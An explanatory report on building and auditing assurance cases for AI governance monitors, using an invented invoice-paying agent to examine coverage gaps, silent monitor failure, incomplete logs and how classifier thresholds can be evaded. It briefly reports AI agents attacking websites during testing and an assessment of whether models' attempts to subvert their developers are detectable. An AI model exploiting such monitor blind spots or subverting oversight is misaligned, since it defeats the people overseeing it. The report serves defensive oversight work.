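# Assurance cases and auditability claims for AI governance monitors

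## What a governance monitor does and who relies on it

An AI governance monitor is software that checks an AI system's actions against a policy, blocks or reports breaches, and records its decisions. Companies install one when they let an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that can operate other software) do things with consequences, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. Researchers also use the terms "runtime guardrails" and "runtime governance", where "runtime" means that the monitor checks each action while the agent is operating, in contrast to testing before release.

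A monitor's vendor is whoever builds it, including an in-house team. Vendors describe their monitors as auditable, verifiable or tamper-proof. These are promises about what someone else could find out, and those who rely on them include the operator and the external auditor. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and the monitor and has to act on alerts. The external auditor is a person or firm outside both vendor and operator who checks their claims and reports to others. To justify such a promise, a vendor needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Writing or criticising an assurance case requires knowing what the monitor consists of.

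### An invented company that pays invoices

Take an invented company whose agent pays supplier invoices. The agent takes 2,000,000 actions a month, counting every invoice it opens, every supplier record it looks up and every payment it drafts or releases. The company's policy has three rules:

- The agent may pay only suppliers on the approved list.
- A human must approve any payment above 10,000 euros.
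- Nobody may split an invoice to keep the parts under that limit.

Software can check the first two rules exactly, by looking for the supplier on the list and comparing the amount with 10,000 euros. The rule on splitting has no such test. Splitting an 18,000-euro invoice into two of 9,000 is a breach, but billing 9,000 euros for each of two separate deliveries in the same week is not, and the two cases can look identical in the payment data. The vendor therefore uses a classifier, a statistical model trained on past examples, to score how closely each payment resembles a split and flag those that score above some threshold.

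We assume 200 splitting breaches a month, or one for every 10,000 actions. We count each breach once, at the payment that completes the split. A real company would not know the true number of breaches, because its staff would see only the splits that the monitor flagged and any that someone later found by chance.

This invented example resembles real proposals. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) describes a procurement agent with an approved-vendor rule and a human approval gate, which the paper sets at 5,000 euros. Koch rates both as well suited to automatic enforcement.

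### From the written policy to the log

The written policy is meant for people, so someone has to turn it into encoded rules, and part of the meaning can get lost. Koch's remedy is to require the same seven fields for every rule, shown here with values that the invoice company's approval rule might have: who acts (the agent), the kind of action (releasing a payment), the resource or outside effect the rule protects (the company's bank account), the condition under which the rule applies (the amount exceeds 10,000 euros and no human approval is on file), the decision (hold the payment and ask a human), the evidence the decision leaves behind (an approval record with a name and a time), and who in the organisation owns the rule (the head of accounts payable).

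The rule on splitting fits those fields badly because nobody can state its condition precisely. An engineer could replace it with a precise rule that flags any two invoices from one supplier within seven days that total more than 10,000 euros. Software can apply that rule perfectly, but it isn't the rule in the policy. It flags honest weekly deliveries whenever two invoices exceed the total, and it misses a split spread over eight days. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that the monitor applies its encoded rule without error, even if it often misapplies the written one. Koch lists this danger, a broad requirement narrowed into a misleading heuristic, among the things to evaluate in any monitor.

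The interception point is where the agent's action passes through the monitor before taking effect, usually a gateway between the agent and the tools it calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven places where a monitor could step in, from the moment the agent forms a plan, through its choice of a tool and the tool's inputs, to the sealing of the record afterwards. Existing systems most often intercept the tool call as it leaves the agent's own environment. This is the last point at which a monitor can stop an action without having to undo anything, which is important for actions such as bank transfers. According to Tallam, checking the plan would be more powerful, but current agent software provides the least support for attaching a monitor at that stage. Wherever the vendor puts the interception point, the monitor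 can't check a payment that goes out by another route. A monitor's coverage is the share of relevant actions that pass through it.

The evaluator takes an intercepted action and returns a decision. It can check the supplier list and the 10,000-euro limit with a lookup and a comparison, but detecting split payments also requires the payment history. Tallam points out that the standard policy engines in corporate security are stateless by design, meaning they evaluate each request on its own and cannot detect a violation that consists of several individually permitted steps. Such an engine would allow two payments of 9,000 euros to the same supplier because each is under the limit. To catch the 
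violation, the evaluator has to store or fetch the history of payments to that supplier, which can itself be wrong or out of date.

A mechanism then carries out the decision. Besides blocking or permitting an action, Tallam lists six other outcomes: pausing the action, escalating it to a human, narrowing what the agent may do, modifying the action's inputs, deferring it until some condition holds, or rolling back something already done. In the invoice company, the monitor can block a payment to an unapproved supplier, and it holds a 12,000-euro payment until a human signs. The operator has to choose how the monitor handles suspected splits. If it holds the payment, some honest suppliers wait for their money, but if it lets the payment go and raises an alert, the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the alert.

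Tallam's design fails closed when the monitor breaks down, meaning that no action proceeds unless every required check succeeds. An outage is then expensive for an accounts department with payment deadlines, so there is likely to be pressure to let actions proceed when the monitor is down. An auditor would want to know which setting was active during an outage.

Finally, Koch says the log should let a third party work out later which policy fired, whether the declared check actually ran, and which person or service owned the decision. For a purchase from an approved vendor, he suggests a signed trace that shows the vendor lookup, the policy decision and the resulting order. A log that recorded only "permitted" for each action would be useless to a third party.

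Both works are better guides to what a monitor needs than to how well one performs. Koch's is a position paper with no experiment. Tallam built the decision-making core and found that decisions took single-digit microseconds and that every trial produced complete records. However, he argues for the design's correctness properties without formally proving them, and he leaves testing with a live agent to later work.

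### Four parties, four needs

The vendor needs evidence that remains valid across customers, preferably evidence it can show without publishing the classifier's threshold, since anyone who knows the threshold can split invoices to stay below it. The operator needs alerts that are mostly right, few enough for its staff to read, and early enough to act on. It must also be able to show afterwards who approved what.

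To check the vendor's claims independently, an external auditor needs the logs, the version of the rules in force on a given date, a second source such as the bank's own payment records, and ideally permission to plant a few breaches and see how the monitor responds. A regulator, the public body that enforces the law, will rarely look at a single payment. It needs auditors' reports that it can compare across companies, and access to the underlying records when something has gone wrong. These needs sometimes conflict with the operator's, because the log most useful to an auditor is full of suppliers' names and bank details, which the operator has good reason not to share widely.

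People in all four positions use the same handful of words for checking, and not always in the same sense. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting, and with two more terms it gives a workable vocabulary:

- An evaluation measures how a system behaves on chosen tests, for instance how many planted splits the monitor flags.
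- An audit compares a system, or the claims about it, with criteria fixed in advance and reports the findings to someone.
- Assurance is the wider and continuing work of establishing that a system has the properties people expect of it, and it covers the process that produced the system as well as the results.
- A certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system or organisation meets a published standard.

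Kim and colleagues treat an audit as one major element of assurance, but acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for nearly all of it. So when a vendor writes "independently audited", a buyer has to ask which assurance activity took place, what criteria it used, and what level of assurance the auditor gave.

### Why outside checking is in demand, and whom the laws bind

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites in 2026, and that the heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluation by independent third parties. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".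 Several laws support that prediction, and they apply to quite different people.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires major frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models) to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed this White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the Associated Press reported it at the time as an agreement to "self-police".

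The European Union's AI Act also covers high-risk systems, most of which are not frontier models. Under Article 12, providers must design these systems so that they can record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have three purposes, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: identifying situations in which the system becomes a risk, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the monitoring that Article 26(5) requires of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such a system.

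The logging duty does not apply yet, and the audience for the logs is not yet in place. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law (Annex I). There is also disagreement about what a sufficient log would contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures lie in who delegated what to whom and whether anyone exercised oversight. Under the invoice company's approval rule, for example, a log can show that a human clicked "approve" in two seconds but not whether she looked at what she was approving.

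Two new California laws, both signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2026, regulate the people who check AI systems. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that nobody has to hire such an organisation as a condition of building or running an AI system. The law does create a mild incentive, because a court hearing a claim for harm may count an audit under the state's criteria as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. Under the statute, published criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a vendor who presents a designated auditor's report as California's approval would be overstating it.

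AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, sets rules on their independence, and from 1 January 2029 bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines that phrase as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law. A governance monitor is an internal control, so whether an audit of one is "covered" depends on whether the monitor is necessary for compliance with a California law.

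Newsom then shortened the timetable. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, moved the agency's deadline for the SB 813 criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for setting up the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order also commissioned recommendations for tougher law, which the agency delivered in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

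The report proposes mandatory state standards, independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it would have the state license the verifying organisations and consider assigning them to companies itself. This responds to worries about auditors who depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit.

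Accounts differ on which companies the standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* refers to major developers of advanced models. This matters to monitor vendors because a vendor that trains a classifier to detect invoice splitting is arguably an AI company too. As of December 2026, the recommendations are not binding. They need legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

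None of this clearly applies to the invoice company. It does not build frontier models, paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, and SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. For now, the most likely reason for an outside check on its monitor is that the company wants one or that a customer, bank or insurer requires one by contract. Such a contract will have to specify what the auditor may see and what counts as a pass.

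## The assurance case for a monitor, premise by premise

Before a contract can specify what counts as a pass, the parties have to agree on exactly what the vendor claims and what would show it to be true. An assurance case puts this in writing. Its top claim is a true-or-false statement. Sub-claims beneath it should together be enough to make it true, and each rests on further sub-claims or on evidence, such as a test report or a log extract. The argument connects these layers by explaining why the sub-claims are enough and why the evidence bears on them.

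For the invoice company's approval rule, the vendor claims that in March the monitor held every payment above 10,000 euros that reached it until a human approved the payment. This is true if the software compares the right amount with the limit, holds any payment that exceeds it, and releases a held payment only after a human approves it. As evidence, the vendor offers the code, the results of trial payments of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 euros, and the approval records for March. The case also includes its context (March, a named version of the software, this company's payment system) and its assumptions, which are things the vendor relies on without showing they are true, such as that staff don't share passwords.

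An auditor also looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might fail. The bank's records might show a 12,000-euro payment on 14 March that nobody approved, which would make the claim false. The trial might have used an older version of the software, which would make its results poor evidence. Or the results might be accurate but fail to establish the claim. If all the trial payments were in euros, for example, the results would not show how the software handles invoices in pounds. Software that compares only the number with the limit would let through an invoice for 9,500 pounds, which is worth 10,925 euros at 1.15 euros to the pound.

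The vendor could answer this defeater with new trials on foreign invoices, or narrow the claim to invoices in euros. It could also leave the defeater unresolved and record how many foreign invoices the company pays, so that readers can judge how much it matters. Any of these is acceptable, but deleting the defeater from the file is not, because the next auditor would have to discover it again.

### Where the method comes from

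Engineers first wrote assurance cases about physical safety, and they call one a safety case when its top claim is that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following design rules for a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules didn't push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. The defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicle industries have since adopted the method.

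Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, and add that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence, but people who write safety cases for a living aren't neutral judges. Critics say that adequate cases are so hard to write and review that readers come away with a false sense of assurance.

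Two notations are in common use. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and a group of companies and academics standardised it in 2011. It draws the case as a tree with a different symbol for each kind of element. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define an argument in CAE as a rule that bridges what we know or assume and the claim we are investigating. The approval rule fits either notation:

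| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | For the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor asserts | Goal | Claim | March payments above 10,000 euros waited for a human |
| Why the parts below are enough | Strategy | Argument | The rule can fail only at the comparison, the hold or the release |
| What supports it | Solution | Evidence | Code, trial payments, approval records |
| Where it applies | Context | Usually the wording of the claim | March, a named version, one payment system |
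| What it takes for granted | Assumption | Usually a note beside the argument | Staff don't share passwords |

Notation matters much less than whether anyone has written the argument. A diagram makes the argument easy to skip, because a box marked "strategy: argue over all rules" looks like reasoning even when there is none. The official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft complained of charts that were yards long.

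### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues made an early proposal to apply the method to frontier AI. They define a safety case by four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They insist that the objective be an outcome. A safety case may include claims about the product ("the design follows the standard") and the process ("we tested it with the best techniques"), but it must also show that the system is safe enough as a result. Monitor vendors often stop at claims about the product or process, so the distinction is useful well beyond frontier models.

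Buhl and colleagues' worked sketch defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and allows a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip it. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. The facts about the system listed under "scope" include an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected violations to staff. The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows how somebody else's safety case can include a monitor as part of the background. If nobody has written an assurance case for the monitor, that part of the larger case is unsupported.

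The literature had grown considerably by August 2025. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them on AI and with a sharp increase from 2024, and found three recurring weaknesses. Many authors claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without saying how good the baseline is. Many cite adversarial testing or audits without saying how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence was. At most 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. The review involved a fair amount of judgement, since the reviewers placed some studies in categories that those studies never used, and they warn of interpretive bias. Still, all three weaknesses are easy to recognise in statements about monitors. For example, if a vendor reports that version 5 misses no more splits than version 4, the invoice company learns very little unless someone has measured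 version 4.

Safety engineers have also taken an interest in how AI researchers use their method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at York, call the debate nascent and want to rethink its foundations.

OpenAI began putting the idea into practice after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on tasks it attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover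 this stage of training but not deployment, whether inside or outside the company.

The procedure is more interesting for a monitor vendor than the aspiration. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives its own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases as a process. That is its own account, and an outsider would have to read a case to judge its quality. Still, an engineer at the invoice company's vendor who didn't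 write the case could write a dissent report in perhaps a week, which seems to me a better use of the time than most further testing.

### The case for the invoice monitor

The top claim for the whole monitor is that, in the stated month, it blocked or reported breaches of the payment policy, and that an outsider can confirm this. Taken literally, the claim covers every breach. No vendor can promise that for a rule that depends on a statistical classifier, so the claim has to include the error rates the vendor is prepared to state. If the monitor missed one split in ten, about 20 of the month's 200 would go through unreported, and the claim could still be true if the vendor had stated that rate beforehand.

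The seven premises come from tracing a breach from the written policy to the auditor and identifying how it could escape notice at each point. In the evidence column, a fingerprint is a short value, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. A seeded breach is one planted on purpose to test whether the monitor catches it.

| Premise | Evidence wanted | Who provides it | Strongest defeater |
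|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version: the monitor that the vendor tested is the one that ran | Matching fingerprints of software, rules, classifier and threshold; a dated list of changes | Vendor for the test, operator for the running system | Someone changed the threshold or the model after the test |
| 2. Rules: the encoded rules express the written policy | A rule-by-rule comparison; sample cases that staff judged by the written policy | Operator, with the vendor's encoding | The encoded rule is a convenient substitute for the real one |
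| 3. Coverage: every relevant action reaches the monitor | The bank's payment list matched against the log; a map of all routes to the bank | Operator and bank | A payment route that nobody listed |
| 4. Decisions: the monitor decides correctly within stated error rates | Results on seeded breaches and on permitted payments | Vendor, preferably repeated by the auditor | The seeded splits are easier to spot than real ones |
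| 5. Effect: decisions take effect and people act on alerts | Trial payments followed through to the bank; times from alert to action | Operator | The money leaves before anyone reads the alert |
| 6. Records: the records are complete, unaltered and true | Means of detecting later changes; comparison with records held elsewhere | Vendor for the log, bank and suppliers for the comparison | The log perfectly preserves an entry that was false from the start |
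| 7. Outside check: someone independent with enough access has checked | A report on what the auditor examined, did and could not see | External auditor | The auditor saw only what the vendor selected |

Nobody can prove that the list is complete. A reviewer who finds an eighth way for a breach to escape has found a defeater for the argument itself, and the vendor must then add a premise or weaken the top claim.

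**Version.** The vendor tested a particular combination of software, encoded rules, classifier and threshold. Suppose it ran the test in January, and in February an engineer raised the threshold because the accounts staff complained about the number of alerts. The January report is still accurate, but it describes a monitor that the company no longer runs. Fingerprints would reveal the change if they covered everything that affects decisions, including the settings. They don't help much when the monitor calls a language model on another company's servers. Lee and colleagues note that such models may change without notice and outside the system owner's control, and the operator may then have only the provider's version label to go by.

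Some changes are harmless. The approved-supplier list may change every day, and adding a supplier should not require retesting the classifier. The case should therefore list in advance which changes invalidate which evidence. Lee and colleagues call these changes update triggers and want every safety case to include them. For the invoice monitor, a new threshold or classifier would require new tests of its decisions, and a new connection to the bank would require a new check of coverage.

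**Rules.** To find gaps like the eight-day split that the seven-day rule misses, the vendor can describe a few dozen cases to the head of accounts payable, have her judge them by the written policy without seeing the monitor's output, and compare her answers with the monitor's. It should also ask a second accountant. If the two disagree about whether a pair of 9,000-euro invoices is a split, there is no settled correct answer, and an error rate that includes such pairs depends partly on whose opinion the vendor used. Only the operator can fix this, by clarifying the policy.

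**Coverage and decisions.** The vendor's error rates don't cover payments that bypass the monitor, such as those a clerk enters directly on the bank's website. Many vendors present test results for the monitor's decisions but don't address coverage, perhaps because they can test a classifier in their own office but need the customer's help to find every way a payment can reach the bank.

**Effect.** The claim should say that a named person received the alert and recorded a decision within a set time. Otherwise an alert could count as "reported" while sitting in a mailbox that nobody opens. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a demanding standard. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. When the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams are expected to pause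 the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the invoice company, if the monitor only raises an alert about suspected splits and doesn't hold them, the payment goes out when nobody responds. Thirty minutes would be quick enough for payments that leave in a batch at the end of the day, but too slow for instant transfers, which settle in seconds. The operator should be able to show what share of alerts someone dealt with before the money left, because an average response time can look good even when every Friday evening alert waits until Monday.

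**Records and the outside check.** Much of the evidence for the other premises comes from the monitor's own log, which shows which version was running, which payments arrived, and when somebody approved them. If the log is false, several premises lose their support at once. Comparing the log with the bank's records is therefore valuable, because neither the vendor nor the operator writes those records.

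The auditor's report then has to connect to the assurance case, and a recent arrangement at OpenAI shows one way to do it. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four named claims, including that its evaluators could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers' intentions. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An auditor of the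 invoice monitor could similarly report on each of the seven premises by name, so that readers can easily see if, for example, nobody examined coverage.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose an auditor has gone through the evidence and thinks each of the seven premises 95% likely to be true. Most people would call that a strong case. But the argument needs all seven, and if they are independent of one another, the probability that all of them hold is

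0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

So there is a 30% chance that the argument fails somewhere. The premises are unlikely to be independent, of course, since several rest on the same log and the same vendor. Fortunately there is a floor that needs no assumption about how they depend on one another. Each premise leaves a 5% chance of failure, and the chance that at least one of them fails can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances:

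P(all seven hold) ≥ 1 − (7 × 0.05) = 0.65.

The probability falls to 65% only if no two premises can be false together. It is 95% if all seven fail together or not at all. A shared cause of failure therefore raises the overall probability if the individual figures stay the same. But an auditor who learns that one engineer at the vendor produced nearly all the evidence should usually lower those figures, which may well reduce the overall probability by more than the overlap raises it.

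To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole argument, however the premises depend on one another, the auditor would need to be about 99.3% sure of each premise, and few people are that sure of claims about an accounts department.

The arithmetic also shows which premises most need further work. Suppose six premises each have a 99% probability of being true, but coverage has only 60% because nobody has yet compared the log with the bank's list. If the premises are independent, the probability that all seven hold is about 56%. Raising the six strong premises to 99.9% increases it only to about 60%, while raising coverage to 80% increases it to about 75%. A vendor in this situation should therefore work on coverage before testing its classifier again.

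The 70% is the probability that all seven premises are true. If the premises are enough to establish the top claim, the claim is at least that probable. It may be more probable, because the claim can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the engineer who changed the threshold after the test may have made the monitor stricter. The share of breaches that the monitor catches is a separate figure, which belongs inside the premise on decisions. If the auditor also doubts that the seven premises are enough, that doubt counts as an eighth item, and at 5% it lowers the floor from 65% to 60%.

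Two safeguards leave less doubt than one when either would be enough on its own. Suppose the company looks for unlisted payment routes by comparing the log with the bank's list and by searching its network for other programs that hold the bank password. If each check would miss a given route one time in five, and for unrelated reasons, both would miss it one time in 25. OpenAI relies on the same reasoning when it describes layers of protection that reduce dependence on any single safeguard. The gain disappears if both checks start from the same incomplete list of bank accounts.

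### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are among the main advocates of greater rigour in assurance cases. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps the familiar structure of claims, arguments and evidence but calls for stricter assessment of the evidence and reasoning. They want case writers to search for defeaters and record them, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a conclusion one already holds. They also want the reasoning to be as close as possible to strict deduction, even though it is written in ordinary language. If the premises imply the conclusion, the remaining doubt is about the premises, which people can examine one at a time and, if they wish, assign probabilities to.

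*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The paper uses Assurance 2.0 because it is among the most developed approaches to quantifying confidence. It acknowledges that the approach may not produce an absolute probability for the top claim, but argues that comparisons would still help with a deployment decision. This modest case for numbers is fairly persuasive. A vendor that has to write down 60% for coverage and 99% for decisions can no longer describe the monitor only as "rigorously tested".

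The best-known criticism comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers who reviewed methods for quantifying confidence in 2017. They found that proponents usually supported a method with an illustrative example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a historical study. They showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. For the invoice monitor, a method that averaged the premises would give 85% confidence if six of them stood at 99% and the seventh, coverage, was known to be false, even though the argument fails without coverage.

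Multiplying avoids that absurdity but doesn't explain where the 95% came from. An auditor can count test results to estimate the classifier's error rates, but has nothing comparable to count for the premise that the encoded rules express the policy. An auditor who says 95% there is reporting a feeling, and a more cautious colleague might say 90%. If they differ like this on all seven premises, the total under independence drops from 70% to 48%, and the floor from 65% to 30%, even though the evidence is the same.

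Practitioners seem to share these reservations. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, list interpretation, subjectivity, scalability and trustworthiness among the problems that have limited the use of quantitative methods. Their proposal lets assessors use vague but meaningful words to express their confidence. The software represents these words as fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership, and users can inspect the rule that combines them. So far they have demonstrated it on one worked example from the car industry. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two identified Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence, and the established mathematical alternatives were identified no more often. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports another difficulty, which practitioners call "confidence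 in confidence": an analyst who has assessed the argument may wonder whether to trust the assessment, and when to stop looking for defeaters.

The numbers for the invoice monitor are best treated as working figures. They show that seven fairly good premises don't make a very good argument, and they help the vendor decide what to test next. A certificate stating "70% assurance" would imply a measurement that nobody had made. The auditor's report should instead give the evidence for each premise and the remaining defeaters, with numbers only where they come from actual counts.

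### What the operator needs from the case

The auditor wants to know whether the claim held over a past period. The operator needs more information from the same assurance case, because they still have to run the monitor, perhaps under conditions that the vendor never tested.

Most of all, it needs operating limits. Lee and colleagues describe an "envelope-constrained" claim that a system is safe within validated limits and that it moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them. It might stop, do less or hand over to a human. The invoice monitor's limits might cover currencies, invoice languages, the age of the payment history and the volume of traffic. Two million actions a month is about 2,700 an hour on average, but accounts departments are busiest at the end of the month, and a vendor that tested at the average rate can't say what happens at five times that rate. If the company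 buys a competitor and inherits 800 suppliers with no payment history, the classifier is outside its limits for all of them. Someone at the company has to recognise this when it happens, and can do so only if the vendor has written the limits in terms that an accountant can check.

The known gaps are the defeaters that the vendor left unresolved. An auditor can simply record a gap, but the operator has to cover it by other means, so it needs to know what can get through, roughly how often, and who should look for it. For example, if the monitor considers only seven days of payments, a clerk could total each supplier's invoices by month and examine those that add up to just over 10,000 euros. The operator should restrict who sees the list of gaps, because it would also be useful to a dishonest employee.

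The operator also needs instructions for when the monitor fails. A setting determines whether payments stop or continue during an outage, but people still have to decide how long suppliers can wait, who may release an urgent payment by hand, and how the company will later check the payments that went out. The operator needs a similar plan for a newly discovered defeater, even though the monitor appears to be working. If an engineer finds that invoices in pounds bypass the limit, someone must have the authority to hold all invoices in pounds that same day.

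The most awkward failure is when the monitor keeps running but silently permits everything. The operator knows how many alerts it usually gets, so a working day with none is a reason to investigate. The operator can also stage a breach each morning before the first payments go out, using a test supplier whose account belongs to the company, and hold the day's payments if no alert arrives.

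## What "auditable" and "verifiable" mean, and the tests behind them

An operator that stages a breach every morning learns whether its own monitor is working. A vendor that calls the monitor auditable or verifiable promises that outsiders could find things out too, and the two words promise different amounts:

- Auditable: an outsider could examine the matter with the records and access available.
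- Verifiable: there is a procedure by which an outsider could establish whether a given claim is true.
- Verified: somebody has carried out such a procedure, and the claim passed.

Splitting is auditable at the invoice company because an auditor with the payment history can look at every pair of invoices from the same supplier. But the claim that nobody split an invoice in March isn't verifiable while accountants still disagree about what counts as a split. The claim that every payment above 10,000 euros had an approval is verifiable, given the bank's list and a complete approval record, but it remains unverified until someone compares the two. Appel and Stark (2020) separate the same two stages in elections: the voting system has to leave a trustworthy paper trail, and in the audit somebody checks the reported result against the paper.

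*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) responded to a wave of AI ethics principles that outsiders had little means of checking. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, and distinguishes this from formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof. Almost any precise claim is verifiable to some degree in this sense. The definition above is stricter because it requires a procedure that settles the question. The paper also acknowledges that some important claims can't be verified at all.

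Other papers define these terms differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls an agent auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its actions, which makes verification part of auditability. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that can be obtained and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This is close to this report's meaning of "verifiable". A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor means by "auditable".

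Vendors also describe monitors as transparent, traceable or explainable. A monitor is transparent if outsiders can see how it works, for instance by reading published code. It is traceable if someone can follow an invoice from arrival through the decision to payment, and explainable if someone can give understandable reasons for a decision. None of these makes a claim verifiable. Published code doesn't show which version ran in March, and a trace contains only the steps the software recorded. An explanation such as "flagged because two invoices in three days total 18,000 euros" may be the real reason or a plausible story added afterwards.

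### Two monitors with identical logs

Suppose two companies each give their auditor a log for March with 1,800,000 entries. The logs are identical, and every entry is well formed. The first company's agent took 1,800,000 actions, but the second company's agent took 2,000,000, and the monitor never recorded 200,000 of them.

Both logs are auditable because an auditor can read the entries and check them against the policy. The claim that the log contains every action is true at the first company and false at the second, but an auditor who has only the log can't tell which is which. "Verifiable" describes what an outsider can find out, so the claim isn't verifiable at either company, even though the first vendor's monitor worked perfectly.

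Zhao and colleagues prove the general point in a few lines. Any rule that bases its verdict on the records must give both companies the same verdict, because their records are the same. If the rule never makes a mistake, that verdict must be "undecidable", since "supported" would be wrong for the second company and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. Signing the log doesn't help, because every signature is still valid if the monitor never recorded an action.

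An auditor with access to other records could tell the two companies apart. The bank's list would reveal any missing payments, and the supplier database may keep its own list of lookups. The auditor could also have the agent carry out 100 harmless actions and check the log for them. If the second monitor drops one action in ten at random, the chance that all 100 appear is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if it drops only the actions that pass through one connection, and none of the 100 use it, the test won't detect the problem.

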